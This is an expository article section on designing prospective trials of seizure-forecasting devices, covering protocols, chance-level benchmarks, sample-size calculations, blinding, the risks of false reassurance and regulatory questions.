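The only prospective test therefore relied on diaries to count seizures, and the tests with EEG-confirmed seizures all used stored recordings. None of these studies gave people live forecasts to act on.

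Most of the newer device studies have aims other than seizure prediction. In *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)*, McWilliam, Viana and colleagues (2025) describe a British trial in which 33 adults will record under-scalp EEG for six months to test whether it improves seizure counts and care. *Monitoring Antiseizure Medication Change Using Ultra Long‐Term Electroencephalogram* (2026) pools under-scalp recordings from nine European centers to study changes of medication. idw's *Epilepsie* (2026) describes a German project, announced in October 2026, that will use AI to try to improve treatment with a stimulator whose electrode lies under the skin on the skull.

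Two efforts are closer to forecasting. The ATMOSPHERE study, whose protocol is *A Digital Intervention for Capturing Real-Time Health Data for Epilepsy Seizure Forecasting* (2026), collects health data from people with epilepsy in real time. Viana and colleagues plan to release some of their recordings for an open prediction contest, which would let outsiders test algorithms on months of data recorded at home. The contest would still be a test on stored data, because the seizures have already happened. The San Francisco trial of daily risk estimates is prospective, but its participants have electrodes inside the skull.

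## What a prospective study of many months must do

A prospective study can still give a misleading result. In *Forecasting seizure likelihood from cycles of self-reported events and heart rate*, the smartwatch pilot, the researchers picked each person's best forecast after seeing the scores. The 2024 diary study ended with usable data from only 25 of the 46 people who joined. Most choices that inflate a result do no harm if researchers make them before collecting data, so a sound study begins with a written protocol.

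### What the protocol has to settle

The protocol should fix the algorithm, including every step that prepares the signal, and the threshold for a warning. If the researchers want to update the algorithm during the study, the protocol also needs a retraining rule, such as retraining after every seizure. The study then tests the rule instead of any single version of the algorithm, and the score has to use each forecast as the software originally issued it.

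A fixed threshold doesn't keep the time in warning fixed, because the signal can drift. Suppose a warning is on for 20% of the first half of a study, when a quarter of the seizures occur, and for 60% of the second half, when the rest occur. It is on for 40% of the time overall, but random warnings with the same pattern would catch more than 40% of the seizures:

$$0.25 \times 20\% + 0.75 \times 60\% = 50\%$$

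A study should therefore calculate the chance level separately for each month, from the time spent in warning that month. Part of the increase may be real skill at recognizing a few months when seizures are frequent, but the patient's recent seizure rate provides that information without a prediction algorithm.

The study must also define its benchmark exactly and in advance, because a team that could choose one afterwards could change its result without changing the algorithm. In *Prospective validation of a seizure diary forecasting falls short*, Goldenholz, Eccleston and colleagues (2024) used a moving average over 84 days, as the group had in 2020, but counted days with a seizure instead of individual seizures. For someone who had nine seizures on three days in that period, the estimated daily risk is 9/84, or 11%, by the old method and 3/84, or 4%, by the new one. The new benchmark is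 harder to beat because several seizures on the same day no longer inflate the estimated risk for every day.

The protocol also has to define success. Kuhlmann and colleagues want researchers to publish the protocol and release the results even if the device fails, so that nobody repeats an approach that didn't work.

### Counting every hour and every patient

Kuhlmann and colleagues ask for continuous, unselected recordings, but no wearable device records all the time. Suppose a patient has 40 seizures during a study, eight of them while the device is charging or off, and the algorithm warns of 24 of the other 32. The algorithm's sensitivity is 75% for the recorded seizures, but the patient is warned of only 60% of all seizures. A study should report both figures. To do so, it needs a second record of seizures, such as a diary or another device, to count the eight that the first device missed.

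The protocol should also specify what the patient sees during a gap. If the display keeps showing the last forecast, a light that turned blue before the battery ran out could stay blue through a seizure.

Researchers should base the main score on lead seizures and fix the required seizure-free interval beforehand. They can report the score for all seizures alongside it.

Results for each patient matter more than pooled results, and the two differed widely in the 2024 diary study. When all participants' days were pooled, the network had an AUC of 0.82 and a Brier skill score of 0.53 against shuffled forecasts. Within individual participants, the AUC was about 0.43 and the median skill score was zero. The moving average had the same pooled and individual AUCs. Pooling again raised both methods' scores because they identified the people with frequent seizures. Goldenholz and colleagues now advise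 against pooled scores.

A study also has to account for everyone who joined. In the diary study, one of the 46 participants was ineligible, three had no seizures, 11 entered too little data, and others dropped out or missed weekly checks. The network did better than the moving average in nine people, or 36% of the 25 analyzed and 20% of the 45 who were eligible. Even 36% is less than the half we would expect if the two methods were equally good. In a study that shows people their forecasts, those who leave because the warnings are useless or upsetting may be the most informative participants.

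### Software for a common standard

Some of these rules can be built into software. *SeFEF* (Carmo, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) presents a free Python program that splits a recording in time order, turns an algorithm's output into hourly or daily forecasts, and calculates the scores. The program also produces a "model card", a standard summary of the data, settings and results.

One study tested three simple models on about 993 days of wristband data from six people. The first used cycles in past seizure times, the second used features of the wristband signals, and the third combined the two. The cycle model's hourly forecasts had a Brier score of 0.01, which looks excellent only because seizures were so rare, and their skill score was about zero. For daily forecasts, every model's average skill score was below zero.

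Carmo and colleagues weren't trying to build a good model, so their results are weak evidence about wristbands. They do show that the program can reveal when a forecast looks good on only one measure. But users must prepare the data themselves. If someone extracts a cycle with a filter that uses future data and then loads the result, the program will split it in time order without detecting the problem. It also defaults to a warning threshold of 50%, which few realistic daily forecasts reach.

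### Why it takes more than a year

Suppose a warning is on for 40% of the time, so that random warnings would catch 40% of seizures, and the researchers hope that the true sensitivity is 60%. They accept a 5% risk of passing a useless algorithm (a one-sided 5% test) and want an 80% chance of passing one that really reaches 60% (80% power). With *p*₀ for the chance level and *p*₁ for the hoped-for sensitivity, the number of seizures they need is about

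$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. This gives 37.1, so they need 38 seizures, and the algorithm passes if it catches at least 21. Chang and colleagues cite a median of 2.7 seizures a month in a large group of diary users. At that rate, 38 seizures take 14 months. If the algorithm needs ten seizures for training first, the total is nearly 18 months.

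The number depends heavily on how long the warning is on:

| Time in warning | Seizures needed to confirm a sensitivity of 60% | Months at 2.7 seizures a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16 | 6 |
| 40% | 38 | 14 |
| 50% | 153 | 57 |

Exact calculations require slightly more seizures than this formula does.

Researchers who plan a study around the sensitivity they saw in training will stop before they have recorded enough seizures. According to *Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility*, the NeuroVista algorithms classed an average of 72% of seizures as high-risk in training and 58% in live use. If a warning is on 40% of the time, confirming a sensitivity of 72% takes 14 seizures, while confirming 58% takes 47.

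Clusters make the study longer. If seizures come in groups of *m*, and the correlation between hits and misses within a group is *r*, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

If seizures come in pairs with a correlation of 0.5, the study needs 57 seizures instead of 38, which takes 21 months. Counting only lead seizures removes the need for this correction but can take even longer. If every seizure belonged to a pair, collecting 38 lead seizures would take 76 seizures in total, or 28 months. *Forecasting Seizures in Dogs with Naturally Occurring Epilepsy* mentions the same loss of statistical power. Lead seizures can also cluster over several weeks, so the final test should use surrogates that preserve this pattern.

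Long recordings are also needed because an algorithm's performance can drift over time, which makes the overall result harder to interpret. An algorithm that catches 70% of seizures in the first seven months and 50% in the next seven, with 19 seizures in each half, averages 60%. It would probably pass, even though by the end it was only slightly better than chance for that patient. With so few seizures, a drop of this size could easily be luck, so the researchers would need to look for the same decline in several patients.

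Zhang and colleagues point out that drug changes may also shift the link between a brain rhythm and a person's seizures. The study should include the months after such a change, because anyone who uses the device for years will go through them.

### Three ways to run the forecasts

In the simplest design, researchers collect new data first and compute the forecasts afterwards. Both prospective diary studies did this for safety. In the 2024 study, participants received forecasts once a month, but only for days that had already passed. The design is cheap, and nobody can be harmed by trusting a forecast. But the researchers have the whole recording by the time they run the algorithm, so they can adjust the method or let later data leak into earlier forecasts. Depositing the finished code with an outside party before the study starts would prevent them from adjusting the method, but the code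 could still contain a filter that uses future data.

If the software runs live and hides its forecasts from the patient, it can't use future data. *Seizure forecasting with epilepsy cycles* calls for methods that work under these conditions. Running live also exposes practical failures. If a watch uploads its data only when its owner opens the app, the forecast for 8 a.m. might not be ready until noon. In the smartwatch pilot, the researchers stored each forecast when the software reissued it, weekly or after a seizure, and never showed participants the forecasts.

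Hiding forecasts from patients gives the cleanest measure of accuracy, because patients can't react to them. But it is awkward for the researchers, since a patient may be out swimming, unwarned, while a computer shows a high risk of seizure. Withholding the forecasts is defensible as long as nobody knows whether they work. Researchers should therefore specify in the protocol how strong the evidence must be to end the hidden phase.

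To test whether forecasting helps patients, a study must show them the forecasts, because hidden forecasts can't make them anxious, prevent injuries or improve their quality of life. The NeuroVista trial showed patients its warnings but had no comparison group.

*User experience of a seizure risk forecasting app* surveyed 53 people who used forecasts in an app. 40% thought the forecast was accurate enough to be useful, and 60% used it for things like scheduling activities or helping their state of mind. The most common reaction to both high-risk and low-risk forecasts was to feel more in control. This is encouraging, but an inaccurate forecast might have the same effect. The users had also chosen to use the forecasts, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most patients.

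### When patients act on a warning

Once patients see the forecasts, they may prevent some of the predicted seizures and make correct warnings look false, as may have happened in the NeuroVista trial. Retraining can add to the problem. Suppose seizures follow 30% of warnings until the patient starts taking a fast-acting drug at every warning, which prevents half of the seizures. Software retrained on the new data would estimate the risk at only 15% and might stop giving the warnings. The patient would then stop taking the drug, and the risk would return to 30%. To prevent this, the software would need a record of when the patient took the drug.

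Patients who see a forecast can also make it look more accurate than it is. Someone who sees a high-risk forecast may watch for symptoms more closely and record more of them in a diary. They might also lose sleep from worry, which could itself bring on a seizure. Someone who sees a low-risk forecast may feel free to stay up late, which could bring on a seizure and make the forecast look less accurate. A study that shows patients their forecasts therefore needs a record of seizures that doesn't depend on the patient's attention, and it can't measure accuracy as cleanly as a study that hides them. It makes sense to establish accuracy with hidden forecasts first and then measure benefit with visible ones.

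Measuring benefit requires a comparison group. Kuhlmann and colleagues say that any study meant to be definitive should be prospective, randomized, controlled and double-blinded. None of the completed human studies of seizure forecasting described so far meets this standard.

Blinding is hard because the comparison group needs forecasts that look real. Shuffled forecasts would show some people a low risk on the days when their risk was highest. The moving average is a better choice because it is a real estimate of risk, and comparing the algorithm with it would also show whether the algorithm gives patients information they couldn't work out for themselves. Some participants would probably still guess which group they were in, because a moving average barely changes from one day to the next. A third group without any forecasts would show whether merely having a forecast makes people feel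 better.

Such a trial also needs many more people than a test of accuracy. With a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation in a quality-of-life score takes about 63 people per group. If forecasts lowered the share of participants who injure themselves in a seizure within a year from 20% to 15%, detecting that change would take about 900 people per group.

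The ATMOSPHERE study, described in *A Digital Intervention for Capturing Real-Time Health Data for Epilepsy Seizure Forecasting*, prepares for a trial of this kind. Its 60 participants will use a smartwatch and an app for up to six months, mainly so the researchers can learn how many people join, how many stay and why others leave. The team hopes that forecasts will eventually reduce injuries and improve quality of life, mental health and people's sense of control. Once the forecasting system is finished, the team will choose the full trial's main outcome with patients and clinicians, then use that outcome to calculate the trial's size.

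### False reassurance

A missed seizure does more harm if the patient was told that the risk was low. Take the forecast from the first section, which gives a 28% chance of a seizure on a quarter of days and 4% on the rest, and suppose it is perfectly calibrated. It persuades someone who had given up driving to drive for an hour on each of the 274 low-risk days in a year. If seizures are equally likely at any hour, the expected number of seizures at the wheel is

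$$274 \times \frac{0.04}{24} \approx 0.46$$

or about one every two years. The forecast was right about the risk every day, and it still made this person's life more dangerous. With a worse forecast, the low-risk days would be riskier still.

In the survey for the 2024 diary study, 80% of 46 people said a low-risk forecast wouldn't change their behavior, and 54% said they would avoid taking risks after a high-risk one. But they answered before receiving any forecasts. Someone who takes risks on days with a 4% chance of a seizure will have no seizure on about 24 of every 25 such days, so after months they could come to trust the forecast more than they should. Goldenholz and colleagues argue that nobody should encourage patients to take risks in low-risk periods unless the system is nearly perfect.

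Clear wording may help. Carmo and colleagues suggest explaining a 20% risk as a seizure on one of every five days with that forecast. A blue light or the word "low" hides the fact that a 4% risk means a seizure on one in 25 such days.

High-risk forecasts are a burden too. Someone with 2.7 seizures a month and a warning that is on for 40% of days would spend 12 days a month under warning. If the warning caught 60% of seizures, at least ten of those days would pass without one. These figures are for the algorithm that passed the test above, so passing doesn't mean a patient would want to live with it.

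### Uses that need less accuracy

According to a 2026 review by Karoly and colleagues, the accuracy a forecast needs depends on its use. They class scheduling diagnostic monitoring and displaying past trends as low-risk uses, and adjusting medication or a brain stimulator as higher-risk ones. Each use would have its own performance threshold and regulatory requirements.

In decision theory, a precaution that imposes a burden *C* and prevents a loss *L* is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above *C*/*L*. A forecast is useful only if it moves the estimated risk across this threshold. For swimming alone, the threshold is so low that even a day with a 4% seizure risk is above it, so the forecast does not change the decision to avoid it.

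Even a weak forecast could be useful for booking a hospital bed, provided that it works far enough ahead for the hospital to plan. If a patient has a 10% chance of a seizure each day, a five-day stay has a 41% chance of including at least one day with a seizure. Moving the stay to five days with a 14% daily risk raises this to 53%.

Developers can't control how people use a forecast, which weakens the argument. A risk calendar meant for booking hospital stays also shows which days look safe for a long drive. If the app shows patients the calendar, developers should also test the calendar for that riskier use.

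Regulators have little guidance for judging seizure-prediction devices. In 2018, Kuhlmann and colleagues listed open questions, including how accurate a device must be, what should serve as the true record of seizures, and whether regulators would accept a device that predicts seizures without treating them. According to the 2026 review, the answers will probably depend on how a device is used. The review suggests judging devices by anxiety, quality of life and sense of control as well as by seizure counts. In *Seizure forecasting tools, biomarkers and devices*, Nasseri, Grzeskowiak and colleagues (2024) write that patients and clinicians need to judge whether a device's performance is acceptable. They mention a calibration method that cut false alarms on scalp EEG by an average of 92% but still wasn't good enough for clinical use.

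Seizure detection is further along than forecasting. Hubbard and colleagues describe a standard that sorts studies of detection devices into phases 0 to 4. Phase 0 studies can use stored data, while phase 4 requires a large prospective study that follows people in daily life at several sites. In 2021 they knew of no phase 4 trial of forecasting with under-scalp EEG.

### What prospective testing doesn't fix

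Even a prospective study needs about 100 patients to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share for whom an algorithm works. At 14 months each, that is almost 117 years of recording in total. A useless algorithm would still pass a significance test at the 5% level in about five of the 100 patients by chance, so the researchers would have to compare the number of patients in whom it passed with five.

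A long prospective study can still have atypical participants. ATMOSPHERE requires participants to have about two seizures a month, to provide enough data for its models. They must also have a smartphone, specifically an iPhone in the second phase. The study excludes people who need specialist mental health care. That may be a reasonable precaution, but if the full trial does the same, it will reveal little about the patients whom warnings might frighten most.

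A weak benchmark also remains weak when the data are new, so a nightly timer could still pass a prospective test against random warnings.

The result also applies only to what the researchers tested. A manufacturer may replace the sensor in next year's watch, and a software update may change how the watch measures heart rate. The trial covers updates made under the tested retraining rule, but not a new algorithm. Repeating a 14-month study for each version would be impractical. Kuhlmann and colleagues suggest that a central authority could test algorithms on recordings it keeps secret, and that regulators might accept the result as proof that an algorithm works. This could catch a new version that performs much worse than the old one, but it couldn't show how patients would respond to it. If developers submitted enough versions, they could also tune them to the secret recordings, as contest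 entrants did with the public leaderboard.
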